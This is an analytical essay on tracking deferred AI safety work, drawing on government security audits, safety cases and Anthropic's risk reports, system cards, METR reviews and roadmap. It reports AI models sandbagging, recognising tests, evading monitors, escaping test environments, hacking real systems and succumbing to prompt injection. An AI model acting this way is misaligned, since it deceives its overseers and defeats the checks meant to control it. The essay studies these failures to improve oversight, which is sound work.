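The inspector general found that the department's agencies often failed to record even basic required information, such as completion dates and milestones, and that the department did not make sure they fixed weaknesses promptly. Officials blamed a lack of resources, but they had no alternative measures in the meantime. The public version of the inspection report leaves out its detailed findings because they could help people break the law, so outsiders can't tell how large the backlog is.

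Congress required the US Department of Veterans Affairs to commission an outside cybersecurity assessment. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, tested five of the department's most important systems and reported 442 findings. According to *Cybersecurity* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the department had fixed 215 of them by October 2024 and 379, or 86%, by July 2025. The department put the cost of dealing with the findings and the wider problems in its security programme at $60.8 million. This estimate is fairly close to being a published figure for safety debt, although it covers familiar computer repairs rather than open scientific problems.

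The department did less well on individual items. Its policy was to fix high-risk weaknesses within 60 days, but two were still open after 17 to 21 months. The planned repair date for one high-risk weakness had passed 15 months earlier, and nobody had updated it. Officials said some repairs were late for reasons that included limited money and staff and a system migration. A plan with an owner and a date can show that a repair is late, but it doesn't provide the engineers to do it.

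GAO's figures also show why a count of closed items is a poor guide to safety. The department had fixed only 51% of the weaknesses in one system, including all three high-risk ones. It had fixed 90% in another system and 84% in a third, but each still had a high-risk weakness open. Ranking the three systems by percentage fixed would put the first one last, even though it was the only one with no high-risk weaknesses open.

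More recently, the department said it had cut the number of plans more than a year old by 93% in fiscal 2025, according to the trade publication FedScoop. This would be a large improvement if it came from repairs, but an agency can also shorten the list by accepting old risks or replacing old plans with new ones. A developer reporting a similar figure should therefore break it down by how it closed each item.

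### Owners who grade their own work

The person who knows a safety gap best is often the one who built the system, and they may want to ship it. Even a careful owner can underestimate how serious a gap is, and a debt card shares this weakness with any other register.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) covers 24 systems, which the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen reviewed under contract. The firm found that the people carrying out routine security assessments were not independent of the systems they supported. The department's independent group could assess only a small share of the systems due for authorisation each year. Some of the weaknesses that assessors found were missing from the plans of action.

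The department rejected the audit's recommendations. It replied that federal guidance doesn't require an independent check of every safeguard before a system goes into use, and that agencies may concentrate on the largest risks. The auditors agreed that the department could concentrate on the largest risks, but said they had seen no evidence that the independent group was doing so.

An AI developer could adopt the approach that both sides accepted. It can't afford an independent review of every card, but it could have outsiders rate the ones with the highest exposure, plus a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, an owner who underrated a gap would keep it out of the review. If outsiders rated the sampled gaps much higher than the owners did, the developer would have good reason to distrust the rest of the register.

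### Gaps that nobody has listed

A register can be incomplete even when the organisation already knows about the gaps. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) examined the Office of Personnel Management, which handles human resources for the federal government. Testing found more than 740 security controls, or required safeguards, missing or only partly in place across 35 of the agency's systems. The agency had only 208 open plans to track them. One plan might cover several controls, so the difference doesn't prove that more than 500 gaps were missing from the register. Still, the number of open plans probably made the agency's security look better than it was.

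Undiscovered gaps are harder to deal with, but a checklist may help people find some of them. Tukur and colleagues sort their 31 types of AI technical debt into seven classes by cause: data and software libraries, models and code, algorithms, design, operations, documentation, and testing. A developer with thirty cards about testing and none about data might reasonably suspect that it had not examined its data properly.

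However, the checklist is limited by the research behind it. The reviewers searched four academic databases and gave priority to leading journals and conferences focused on software engineering. The list would not include problems that appear only in a company's internal records or are too new for researchers to have written about. The reviewers also collected 26 recommendations about security but only 8 about safety.

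Another way to find gaps is to start with people who have already been hurt. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, created the Register of AI Risks & Remedies in a research collaboration with the charity Oxfam. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) describes 103 entries drawn from investigations, court cases, media coverage and technical reports. The register ranks risks by severity and records who bore the harm and how ready the remedies are.

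Chakravorti's examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content. A developer that looks only for ways its model might misbehave could easily miss the last two. The doctor's tool could work perfectly and still leave the doctor worse at the job, and the Kenyan worker was harmed while helping to make AI systems safer.

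A debt card would be better with a field for who bears the cost, which an entry like "Exposure: $10,000" doesn't show. In the Swahili example, the developer saves ten days of work, while the people who may lose money are mostly its Swahili-speaking users.

The Tufts and Oxfam register covers AI in general and doesn't track what any one company has left undone, so it can't replace a developer's own list. It also depends on journalists, courts or researchers noticing a harm. Chakravorti suggests comparing the register with Anthropic's share prospectus to find material for a proposed "Public Risk Statement", and developers could also compare it with their internal registers. For each of the 103 entries, they would ask whether their own product could cause that harm and which safety claim rules that out.

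Neither list would reveal a completely new kind of failure, so some developers may get more from better tests than from better records. For example, Apollo Research could note on a card that Astra's awareness of being tested had weakened the results, but it would need a different test to find out how Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

Recording gaps also takes time away from testing. Suppose a safety team has 20 working days and 30 known gaps. If a full debt card takes half a day, writing all 30 would take 15 days and leave only 5 for testing, which is too little for the 16-day Swahili test. It seems much better to write full cards for the four most serious gaps and a single line for each of the others, which would take about 2 days and leave enough time for the test.

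In the VA case, however, the department's technology chief said that earlier audits had already identified many of MITRE's overall findings. If that is right, the department needed to fix known problems more than find new ones, and further tests would mostly have confirmed what it knew.

### Adding up the entries

A developer that has found its gaps and rated them honestly may want a single total for its board. Adding up the cost of the work is fairly straightforward, as long as the developer counts each repair once, even if it closes two gaps.

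Exposure is harder to add up because safeguards back each other up. Suppose a harmful request must get past a filter and then a monitor, each of which misses 1 in 10. If their misses are unrelated, 1 harmful request in 100 gets through. But if both were trained on the same mostly English data, they may miss the same requests in Swahili, and nearly 1 in 10 would get through. The two debt cards would each show a 1 in 10 miss rate in both cases, even though almost ten times as many harmful requests get through in the second.

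The same problem affects decisions about what to fix first. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, considers the common practice of giving each possible repair a priority and working down the list until the money runs out. When the benefits of repairs are uncertain and correlated, this practice conflicts with choosing the set of repairs that reduces risk the most.

A simpler case shows how overlap can mislead a team that has time for only two of three repairs. Repairs A and B would each prevent $100,000 of expected harm, but they block the same attack, so doing both prevents no more than doing one. Repair C would prevent $60,000 of expected harm from a different attack. If the team ranks the repairs by how much harm each would prevent on its own, it will choose A and B and prevent $100,000 of harm, when A and C would have prevented $160,000. The team could see this from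 the register only if each card listed the other gaps that share its cause or that the same repair would close.

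## What does a safety case reveal about work left undone?

A safety case can show how much of the argument for a system's safety depends on each piece of unfinished work. A reader who finds a claim with weak evidence can see which other claims would fail with it. A register usually doesn't show this, because it lists the gaps separately. But counting the weak claims in a safety case is a poor way to measure postponed work, because the total depends heavily on how the argument is divided into claims.

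### From a top claim to the evidence

Safety cases spread after a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. Until then, companies in sectors such as energy and transport had mostly shown that they followed design rules, which gave them little reason to ask whether the whole system was safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to use safety cases for the most capable AI systems. The developer has to argue that its system is safe enough, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

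The developer starts with an objective. In one sketch, Buhl and colleagues require a model to have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer then describes the scope, including who can use the model and with what safeguards. It breaks the objective into narrower claims until it can support each one with evidence, and states its confidence in each. In the sketch, the developer argues that the model couldn't cause such a disaster even if it tried. To support this, the developer sets a limit for each dangerous ability and reports tests in which the model stayed below the limits.

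A very simple safety case for the chatbot with the missing Swahili test might look like this:

- Top claim: the chatbot is safe enough for the public to use in 13 languages.
- Claim A: it refuses dangerous requests in all 13 languages. The evidence is a set of tests in 12 of them.
- Claim B: if it does give someone dangerous instructions, staff can step in before that person acts on them. The evidence is a series of timed drills.
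- Claim C: the chatbot has no other serious way of causing harm. The evidence is a hazard review.

Claim A is an open claim because the tests left out Swahili. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common system for drawing safety cases, engineers draw a small diamond under any claim they have yet to develop. Here they could split Claim A by language and put a diamond under the Swahili claim. A reader could then see which work is missing and that the top claim depends on it.

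A claim can also become open after release. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for some extra training and a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools. Once the changes exceed those allowances, the developer must write a new safety case. Until then, it has deferred safety work, even if every claim had good evidence at release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for neglecting this, because a safety case is meant to help people manage hazards throughout a system's life.

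### Defeaters and residual doubts

People who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe, so they may overlook evidence against it. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby try to counter this in Assurance 2.0, their method for writing and assessing such cases. They ask writers to search for reasons the argument might be wrong and to record each one as a "defeater", along with its resolution. A defeater may challenge a claim, the evidence for it, or the reasoning that connects the two.

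"Nobody tested Swahili" is a defeater for Claim A. The developer can respond in several ways, only one of which involves running the test.

| Response | What happens to Claim A | Is the test still undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test, and the chatbot passes | The evidence now supports it | No |
| Block Swahili for now | It shrinks to 12 languages | Yes, but the claim no longer needs it |
| Argue that results in the other languages carry over | It holds if that argument is sound | Yes, but it may be unnecessary |
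| Accept the doubt and record why | It holds with a residual doubt | Yes |
| Leave the defeater unanswered | It stays open | Yes |

The argument that results carry over can have its own defeaters. Someone might object that the chatbot learned from far more text in the other 12 languages than in Swahili, and the developer would have to answer that objection too.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a safety case's authors can't resolve every defeater. The authors may consciously judge a remaining risk acceptable or unavoidable, as long as they record that judgement in the case. Only some of these residual doubts are deferred work. An engineer could run the Swahili test in ten days, but nobody can fully settle how a chatbot will respond to requests that no one has thought of yet. A ledger of deferred work should include the residual doubts that more work could reduce. Otherwise a developer could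 shorten the ledger by relabelling postponed tests as unavoidable uncertainty.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose a top claim is true only if five sub-claims are all true, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

The developer can also work out a minimum without assuming independence. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 × 5%, or 25%, and the chance that all five hold is at least 75%. It is exactly 75% if no two claims ever fail together, and rises to 95% if they only ever fail all at once. To be at least 95% sure of the top claim, however its sub-claims were related, a developer would need to be 99% sure of each of the five.

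These figures are only as reliable as the 95% estimates, and one mistake can affect all five. Suppose the estimates all come from the same set of tests, and the developer then finds that the model could detect that it was being tested. The developer's confidence in each claim might drop to 60%. Even if the claims were otherwise independent, the chance that all five hold would fall from 77% to about 8%.

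The calculation also leaves out claims that nobody wrote down. For example, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) listed real-time filters among its protections against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company was running some of its traffic without them at the time. An estimate of how well the filters worked would not have revealed this, because it depends on the unwritten claim that the filters are on.

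Doubts about a safety case's argument matter most when the safety target is very strict. Suppose a developer concludes that its model meets a target of at most a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster per year, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is wrong. If the yearly chance of disaster in that case is 1 in 1,000, the overall chance is about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the target. More tests showing that the model meets the target would hardly help unless they also made the developer more confident in its reasoning.

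### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he found that the aircraft's safety case, prepared between 2001 and 2005, should have identified the danger.

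The defence company BAE Systems did most of the work on the safety case for a project team at the Ministry of Defence. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation that somebody should do further work. The risk of fire near a hot-air duct was both open and unclassified, and Haddon-Cave concluded that the duct had most likely ignited the fuel in 2006.

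At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. QinetiQ, another defence company, was supposed to provide independent advice, but its staff approved the work without reading the reports. The ministry's project team later assessed the outstanding hazards itself, and wrongly rated the risk of a fire near the duct as "tolerable".

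Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for more than 30 years. The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

Even a crude count of open hazards would have been useful here. A safety case with 40% of its hazards still open can't plausibly be finished, and anyone who knew that figure could have refused to sign. But the count would have become misleading once the project team started rating the outstanding hazards. Rating the fire risk as tolerable took it off the list without making the duct any safer.

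The Nimrod was also a relatively easy subject for a safety case, because engineers had decades of experience with aircraft fires. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of AI systems with much more dangerous capabilities. They also note that critics think safety cases can create false confidence. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, they add, but there is little empirical evidence on how well they work.

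### The claims in Anthropic's August report

The misalignment part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case, though Anthropic doesn't call its periodic risk reports safety cases. It assesses whether the company's models might deliberately tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that leads to catastrophe. It covers the period up to 15 July 2026 and focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and the slightly more capable "Model 2", which Anthropic keeps for internal use.

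In this argument, misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears in a wide range of situations, so that tests ought to reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. It is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. The table gives Anthropic's eight main claims in plainer language.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong abilities to act or reason covertly | "unlikely" |
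| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | "low" |
| 3 | The models have severe pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about | "very unlikely" |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe context-dependent misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about | "low" |
| 5 | Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | "likely" |
| 6 | Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | "somewhat likely" |
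| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen | "sufficient" |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody creates on purpose | "low" |

Anthropic combines these claims by treating the risk from each type of misalignment as a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated

Claim 3 addresses the probability of unknown pervasive misalignment, and Claim 6 addresses how much of the resulting harm would be left unmitigated. Anthropic describes both in words instead of numbers. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means Anthropic would prevent 60% of the harm, the risk would be 2% × 40%, or 0.8% of the harm that such a model could do if nobody stopped it.

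Both estimates depend on Claim 1, because a model with strong covert abilities could hide its misalignment during tests and then hide its actions from the people trying to stop it. If Claim 1 were false, the probability might be 20% and the unmitigated share 90%, for a risk of 18%. That is more than 20 times higher than if the claim held. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. He also rejects Claim 6 for a similar reason. If pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, detection has already failed badly, so Anthropic probably won't have mitigated the harm either.

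The support for Claim 3 has the same weakness. Anthropic supports it with four claims, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with models it deliberately trained to misbehave, the training of the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. It grades two of these conclusions "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", then reaches "very unlikely" overall. Combining weaker evidence into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if the lines of evidence are independent. Suppose each would fail to reveal a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. All four would then fail together about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). But if there is also a 10% chance that the model can defeat all four by hiding its misalignment, all four would fail about 11% of the time. Adding a fifth line of evidence with the same vulnerability would barely change that figure.

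Anthropic also lists four limitations, which work much like defeaters:

- The models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, which would undermine Claim 1.
- Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, which would make experience with earlier models less relevant.
- The models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken the alignment assessment.
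- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, which would undermine Claim 4.

The limitation on covert capabilities is especially hard to resolve because Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 comes largely from tests. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert abilities might also detect when it is being tested, although some of Anthropic's other evidence is a little reassuring. The report also includes an assessment of the argument by Anthropic's model Claude, which raised the concern that training may have taught the models to do well on the alignment assessment without making them safer. Assurance 2.0 would require the authors to include both objections in the case, beside the claims they challenge, and explain how they had resolved each one.

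Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low but not negligible" in February. According to Mowshowitz, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because recent cybersecurity incidents had increased its uncertainty. This resembles a residual doubt about the whole case. It seems better than ignoring the incidents, but it makes the rating harder to check, because a reader can't tell which claims have become less certain or what work would restore confidence in them. Mowshowitz also notes that the overall risk could hardly have been "very low" when Claim 8 alone puts one part of it at "low", and would be inclined to call it "medium".

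### What Anthropic leaves for later

Some of the unfinished work is outside the scope of the argument. Anthropic assesses the misalignment risk from the models it had on 15 July, including the chance that those models could corrupt future ones, but doesn't assess the risk from future models themselves. It would therefore need a new argument for any model much more capable than Model 2. Anthropic reviews a new model before using it internally, but that review is much shorter, and most or all of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model.

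Anthropic has promised some other work only if it is required. One of the eight routes to catastrophe that the company considers is a model planting hidden weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that mitigation "should be possible" and that the company "would invest the resources necessary if required". The claim remains open because Anthropic has yet to show that the mitigation would work, and the promise has no trigger or date. Mowshowitz asked the company to say when the work would be required, what it would involve and what Anthropic would do at that point.

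The February report was similarly vague about misalignment. Anthropic wrote in its summary that it hoped to improve its assessments and mitigations as models became better at subverting them. An outsider could not later tell whether Anthropic had done this work on time, or at all. To record the work in a ledger, Anthropic would need to name the claims it expected to become weaker and the evidence that would support them again.

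### METR's reviews

A developer that writes its own safety case also decides which claims to treat as open, so outside review is important. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of both reports.

METR's (2026) review of the February report illustrates how a claim can be open and still be true. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable one, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR thought the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating AI research well before automating it completely.

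METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because other evidence had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. In safety debt terms, the gap in the evidence had negative interest, because other people had done some of the work Anthropic needed. Anthropic still had to design a better survey and make other improvements that METR recommended.

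In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the part of the August report that contains the eight claims. The reviewers called it "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. After hearing from Anthropic, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its method, but kept all its conclusions.

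Reviewers with only the report can check whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but not whether it left out contrary evidence. A redacted review at least shows that a review took place, but if a company vetoes a review, the public may never learn that it existed.

METR had much better access for its November review, which covered the part of the August report on automated research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed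 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's threshold is the point at which the automation of AI research doubles the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic regards this as a possible early warning of a much more extreme acceleration. It believed that AI was already speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR could doubt that the speedup was less than twofold and still agree that the risk was low, because AI progress could cross the threshold before the risk became high.

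The disagreement about the pace of research could decide whether a ledger shows some of Anthropic's projects as late, because the company's policy ties some of its plans to the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a list of four projects that Anthropic planned to complete by the time its models reached that threshold, including ambitious research on security and comprehensive records of all critical AI development. Mowshowitz thought the company was not close to completing them all. If that is right and the models had crossed the threshold by July, some of the work was already overdue, but it was still on schedule if Anthropic was right about the threshold.

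METR also published this review nearly four months after the date it covers. In that time, a developer could complete some of the work, but it could also train a more capable model, which would make the question more urgent. When a deadline depends on a threshold and people dispute whether a model has reached it, it would be safer to start the work once that seems plausible than to wait until everyone agrees.

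### Can open claims be counted?

Counting the claims in Anthropic's two reports gives a misleading picture of the change between them. The February argument about sabotage (Anthropic's earlier term for this type of risk) had four main claims, and the August argument about misalignment had eight. But in February Anthropic discussed its safeguards and "other pathways" to harm outside the numbered claims, and in August it turned similar material into Claims 5, 6 and 7. Stating an assumption as a claim makes it easier to challenge, so a developer shouldn't look worse for doing it.

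A developer could also lower its count of open claims by merging them. Combining five open claims into one broad claim would leave the same amount of work to do. Similarly, adding 20 easy claims with excellent evidence would lower the percentage of open claims without closing any gaps.

It would be better to weight each claim by how much the risk depends on it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the risk from unknown pervasive misalignment was 0.8% if Claim 1 was true and 18% if it was false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is false. The overall risk is then 90% of 0.8% plus 10% of 18%, or 2.52%, which is 1.72 percentage points higher than if Claim 1 were certain to be true. Now suppose another claim has a 40% chance of being false, but if it were false, the risk would rise only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Doubt about that claim adds only 0.16 percentage points, even though the claim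 is more likely to be false.

To calculate such weights, a developer would have to turn its wording into numbers, but people interpret the same words differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a probability of up to 10%, while the US intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. "Somewhat likely" isn't on either scale. The difference between a 1% and a 10% chance of catastrophe is too large to leave to the reader's interpretation. If a developer published a range for each phrase, readers could at least see how much the result depended on the interpretation.

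Even good weights would measure exposure rather than the work left. The less important claim might take three weeks of routine testing to close, while Claim 1, which matters most, could have no estimate of the work needed. A developer could still report the weight, any estimate of the work and the scientific problem separately. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise argue that no single measurement can express how much confidence a case deserves.

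Following one claim from report to report may be more informative than any total. In February, Anthropic headed one of its claims "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment". By August, the closest equivalent was that the models were "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The two claims differ somewhat in scope, but the later one is more cautious. This suggests Anthropic could rely less on its models' weaknesses, and so had more need of the detection methods that don't exist yet.

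## What do companies publish about known problems and promised work?

AI developers disclose many of their models' problems, and Anthropic also publishes a dated list of safety work that it plans to do. But the disclosures and the list barely connect. A system card can describe a weakness without giving a date for fixing it, and Anthropic's list gives deadlines but doesn't identify the weaknesses that will remain after the company meets them. For eleven months, some of Anthropic's traffic also lacked one of the company's main safeguards against biological weapons, which no card or list showed because Anthropic hadn't noticed.

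### Known problems in system cards

To enter a disclosed problem in a ledger, a reader needs a measure of it, a planned fix, an owner and a date. OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability and covert sandbagging include no planned fix, owner or date. The automated monitoring the company added is a stopgap and doesn't show whether anyone is working on a fix.

System cards contain many measurements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long. Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog, selected these figures about Fable 5's faults.

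| Problem | Fable 5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest summaries of code | 4.6% | 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 |
| Successful prompt injection during coding | 0.41% | 2.09% for Opus 4.8 |
| Sabotage that a monitor misses | 0% if the model writes out its reasoning | 9.2% if it stops |

The rate of dishonest summaries seems to have fallen by a factor of 14, but the comparison is between Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5, which belongs to a more capable class of model. The comparison for prompt injection uses yet another model. Readers would need results from the same test on each successive model to tell whether a fault is shrinking.

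Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model will read. Digital Applied gives the 0.41% success rate and notes that the testers made 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 56% chance of getting through at least once. If it is the chance of getting through at least once in 200 attempts, the exposure is more than 100 times smaller, so a ledger would need to record how many attempts the rate covers as well as the rate itself.

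The sabotage result is probably the most useful of these figures, because it shows what the safeguard depends on. If a later Claude model became harder to monitor, as Astra did, readers would already have a rough idea of how much protection Anthropic could lose.

Comparing several cards from one developer is harder than expected. Anthropic gives its models an overall rating for the risk from misalignment. In June, it rated the risk from Fable 5 "very low". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same rating but noted that the risk was higher than for previous Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic then raised the rating to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

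These ratings can't show how quickly the risk grew. The risk rose between Sonnet models, but the rating stayed the same because "very low" covers a range. The new models had little effect on the later rating change, because Anthropic had already raised the rating for its existing models in August. An accountant would call that a change in estimate and keep it separate from any new obligation. Someone who read only the cards might wrongly conclude that Fable 5.1 was more dangerous than Fable 5.

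Tests can also stop being informative. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest tests of how well its models can automate research have saturated, so better models no longer score noticeably higher. A ledger based on those tests would show no change while the models kept improving.

Anthropic logs corrections at the front of some system cards. One day after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company removed a quotation that had come from an older model. A ledger of safety gaps would need a similar log, or a developer could quietly rewrite an entry after something went wrong.

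### Cases disclosed after the event

Companies also report problems that have already caused trouble. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others also escaped from internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems.

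OpenAI could use these 19 cases to test its system cards by checking whether it had warned of each weakness in an earlier card. If it had warned of 15, the cards would be a fairly good guide to what might go wrong. If it had warned of only three, the cards probably leave out most of the important gaps.

One company's disclosure can also help another find its own gaps. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar noted that the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but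 then concluded that it was in a simulation.

A company still chooses which cases to describe. The Next Web reports that Anthropic completely redacted one incident from its August risk report. Claude, which had reviewed the draft with access to internal documents, considered the incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to disclose, in general terms, when it redacts part of a risk report, so readers can know that something is missing without knowing how much it would have changed their view.

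### Anthropic's schedule of promised work

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the closest thing to a public schedule of deferred safety work. Anthropic (2026) gives target dates for work on security, safeguards and policy, and until October it also had one for alignment. The company hopes that public deadlines will push its departments to coordinate. All full-time employees can read the complete roadmap, but the public version leaves out some details that might help attackers or reveal valuable technology.

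The table combines the roadmap with Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of completed, changed or dropped goals. The table lists the two security research projects that Anthropic began in April as separate goals.

| Goal | Set in | Target | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | February | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March |
| Choose and begin ambitious security research | February | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
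| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | February | 1 July 2026 | Completed by 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | February | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October |
| Automate red-teaming | February | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October |
| Automate investigations of attacks | February | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Monitor all critical AI development | February | 1 January 2027 | Open |
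| Make wide-ranging security improvements | February | 1 July 2027 | Open, enlarged 19 October |
| Study an extremely secure research environment | April | 15 May 2026, then 30 September | Completed 30 September |
| Build a way to verify which model produced an output | April | 30 September 2026 | Completed 30 September |
| Propose a policy on embedded outside evaluators | October | 15 December 2026 | Open |
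| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI, or explain why not | October | 15 January 2027 | Open |

In eight months, Anthropic had set 12 goals, completed six and retired one, leaving five open. Six of the 12 had reached their original target dates, and Anthropic clearly met only two of those dates. It announced the completion of two others one day and seven days after their targets, so it may have finished them on time. It postponed the study of a secure research environment by four and a half months and retired the alignment goal 18 days after its deadline. It completed the red-teaming goal almost three months early.

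The goals also vary widely in size. Anthropic only had to write an internal report to complete one of them, but to complete the security improvements it has to make "a strong majority" of the changes on a long list. The percentage of goals completed is therefore a poor measure of how much work remains, as was the percentage of computer weaknesses that the Department of Veterans Affairs had fixed.

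Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic already paid outsiders for finding jailbreaks, or ways past its filters, and wanted an internal red-teaming method at least as good as all of them combined. It built an automated system and compared it with the best human submission on eight questions against each of three generations of filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

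This is strong evidence that the system works, and Anthropic had published the test it would use in February. But hundreds of people can find more between them than the best single submission shows. If each found a different jailbreak, the system could beat every individual and still miss most of the jailbreaks. Anthropic judged the system's findings more substantial overall, but it was assessing its own system. The published comparison also covers only biological weapons, whereas the original goal included chemical ones. Completing this goal creates more work, because every jailbreak the system finds is a safety gap until someone closes it.

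The postponed study is a good example of openly deferring work. Anthropic explained that it had moved resources to the broader security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It then completed an inventory of the controls it would need and built prototypes to see how much they would slow staff down, but did little on physical security. Its claim to have "broadly achieved" the goal seems fair. Anthropic (2026) made a smaller mistake in the version of 5 May, giving the new deadline as 15 September instead of 30 September, and didn't correct it for twelve weeks.

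The alignment goal is harder to grade. Anthropic had promised to check samples of its training data against Claude's constitution, a document that sets out the principles the company wants Claude to follow. The checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed, so it stopped running them routinely. That may be sensible, although the checks were meant to catch only inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect. Anthropic had also promised to thoroughly red-team its arguments for believing that its models are aligned. It did some of this red-teaming, but less than it had intended.

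When Anthropic retired the goal, this unfinished red-teaming lost its public deadline. The roadmap now has no dated alignment goal. Anthropic still lists systematic alignment audits among the work it expects to have mostly done by the time its models can dramatically accelerate research, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. Anthropic also set no public goal for a major project, begun after it wrote its report, to improve how it retains data for some future models. It decided that its internal processes would keep the project on track without one.

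To fix this, Anthropic could close each goal with a list of the unfinished work and where it went. It could also name an owner for each goal. Its policy currently makes one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out all of it.

### From commitments to goals

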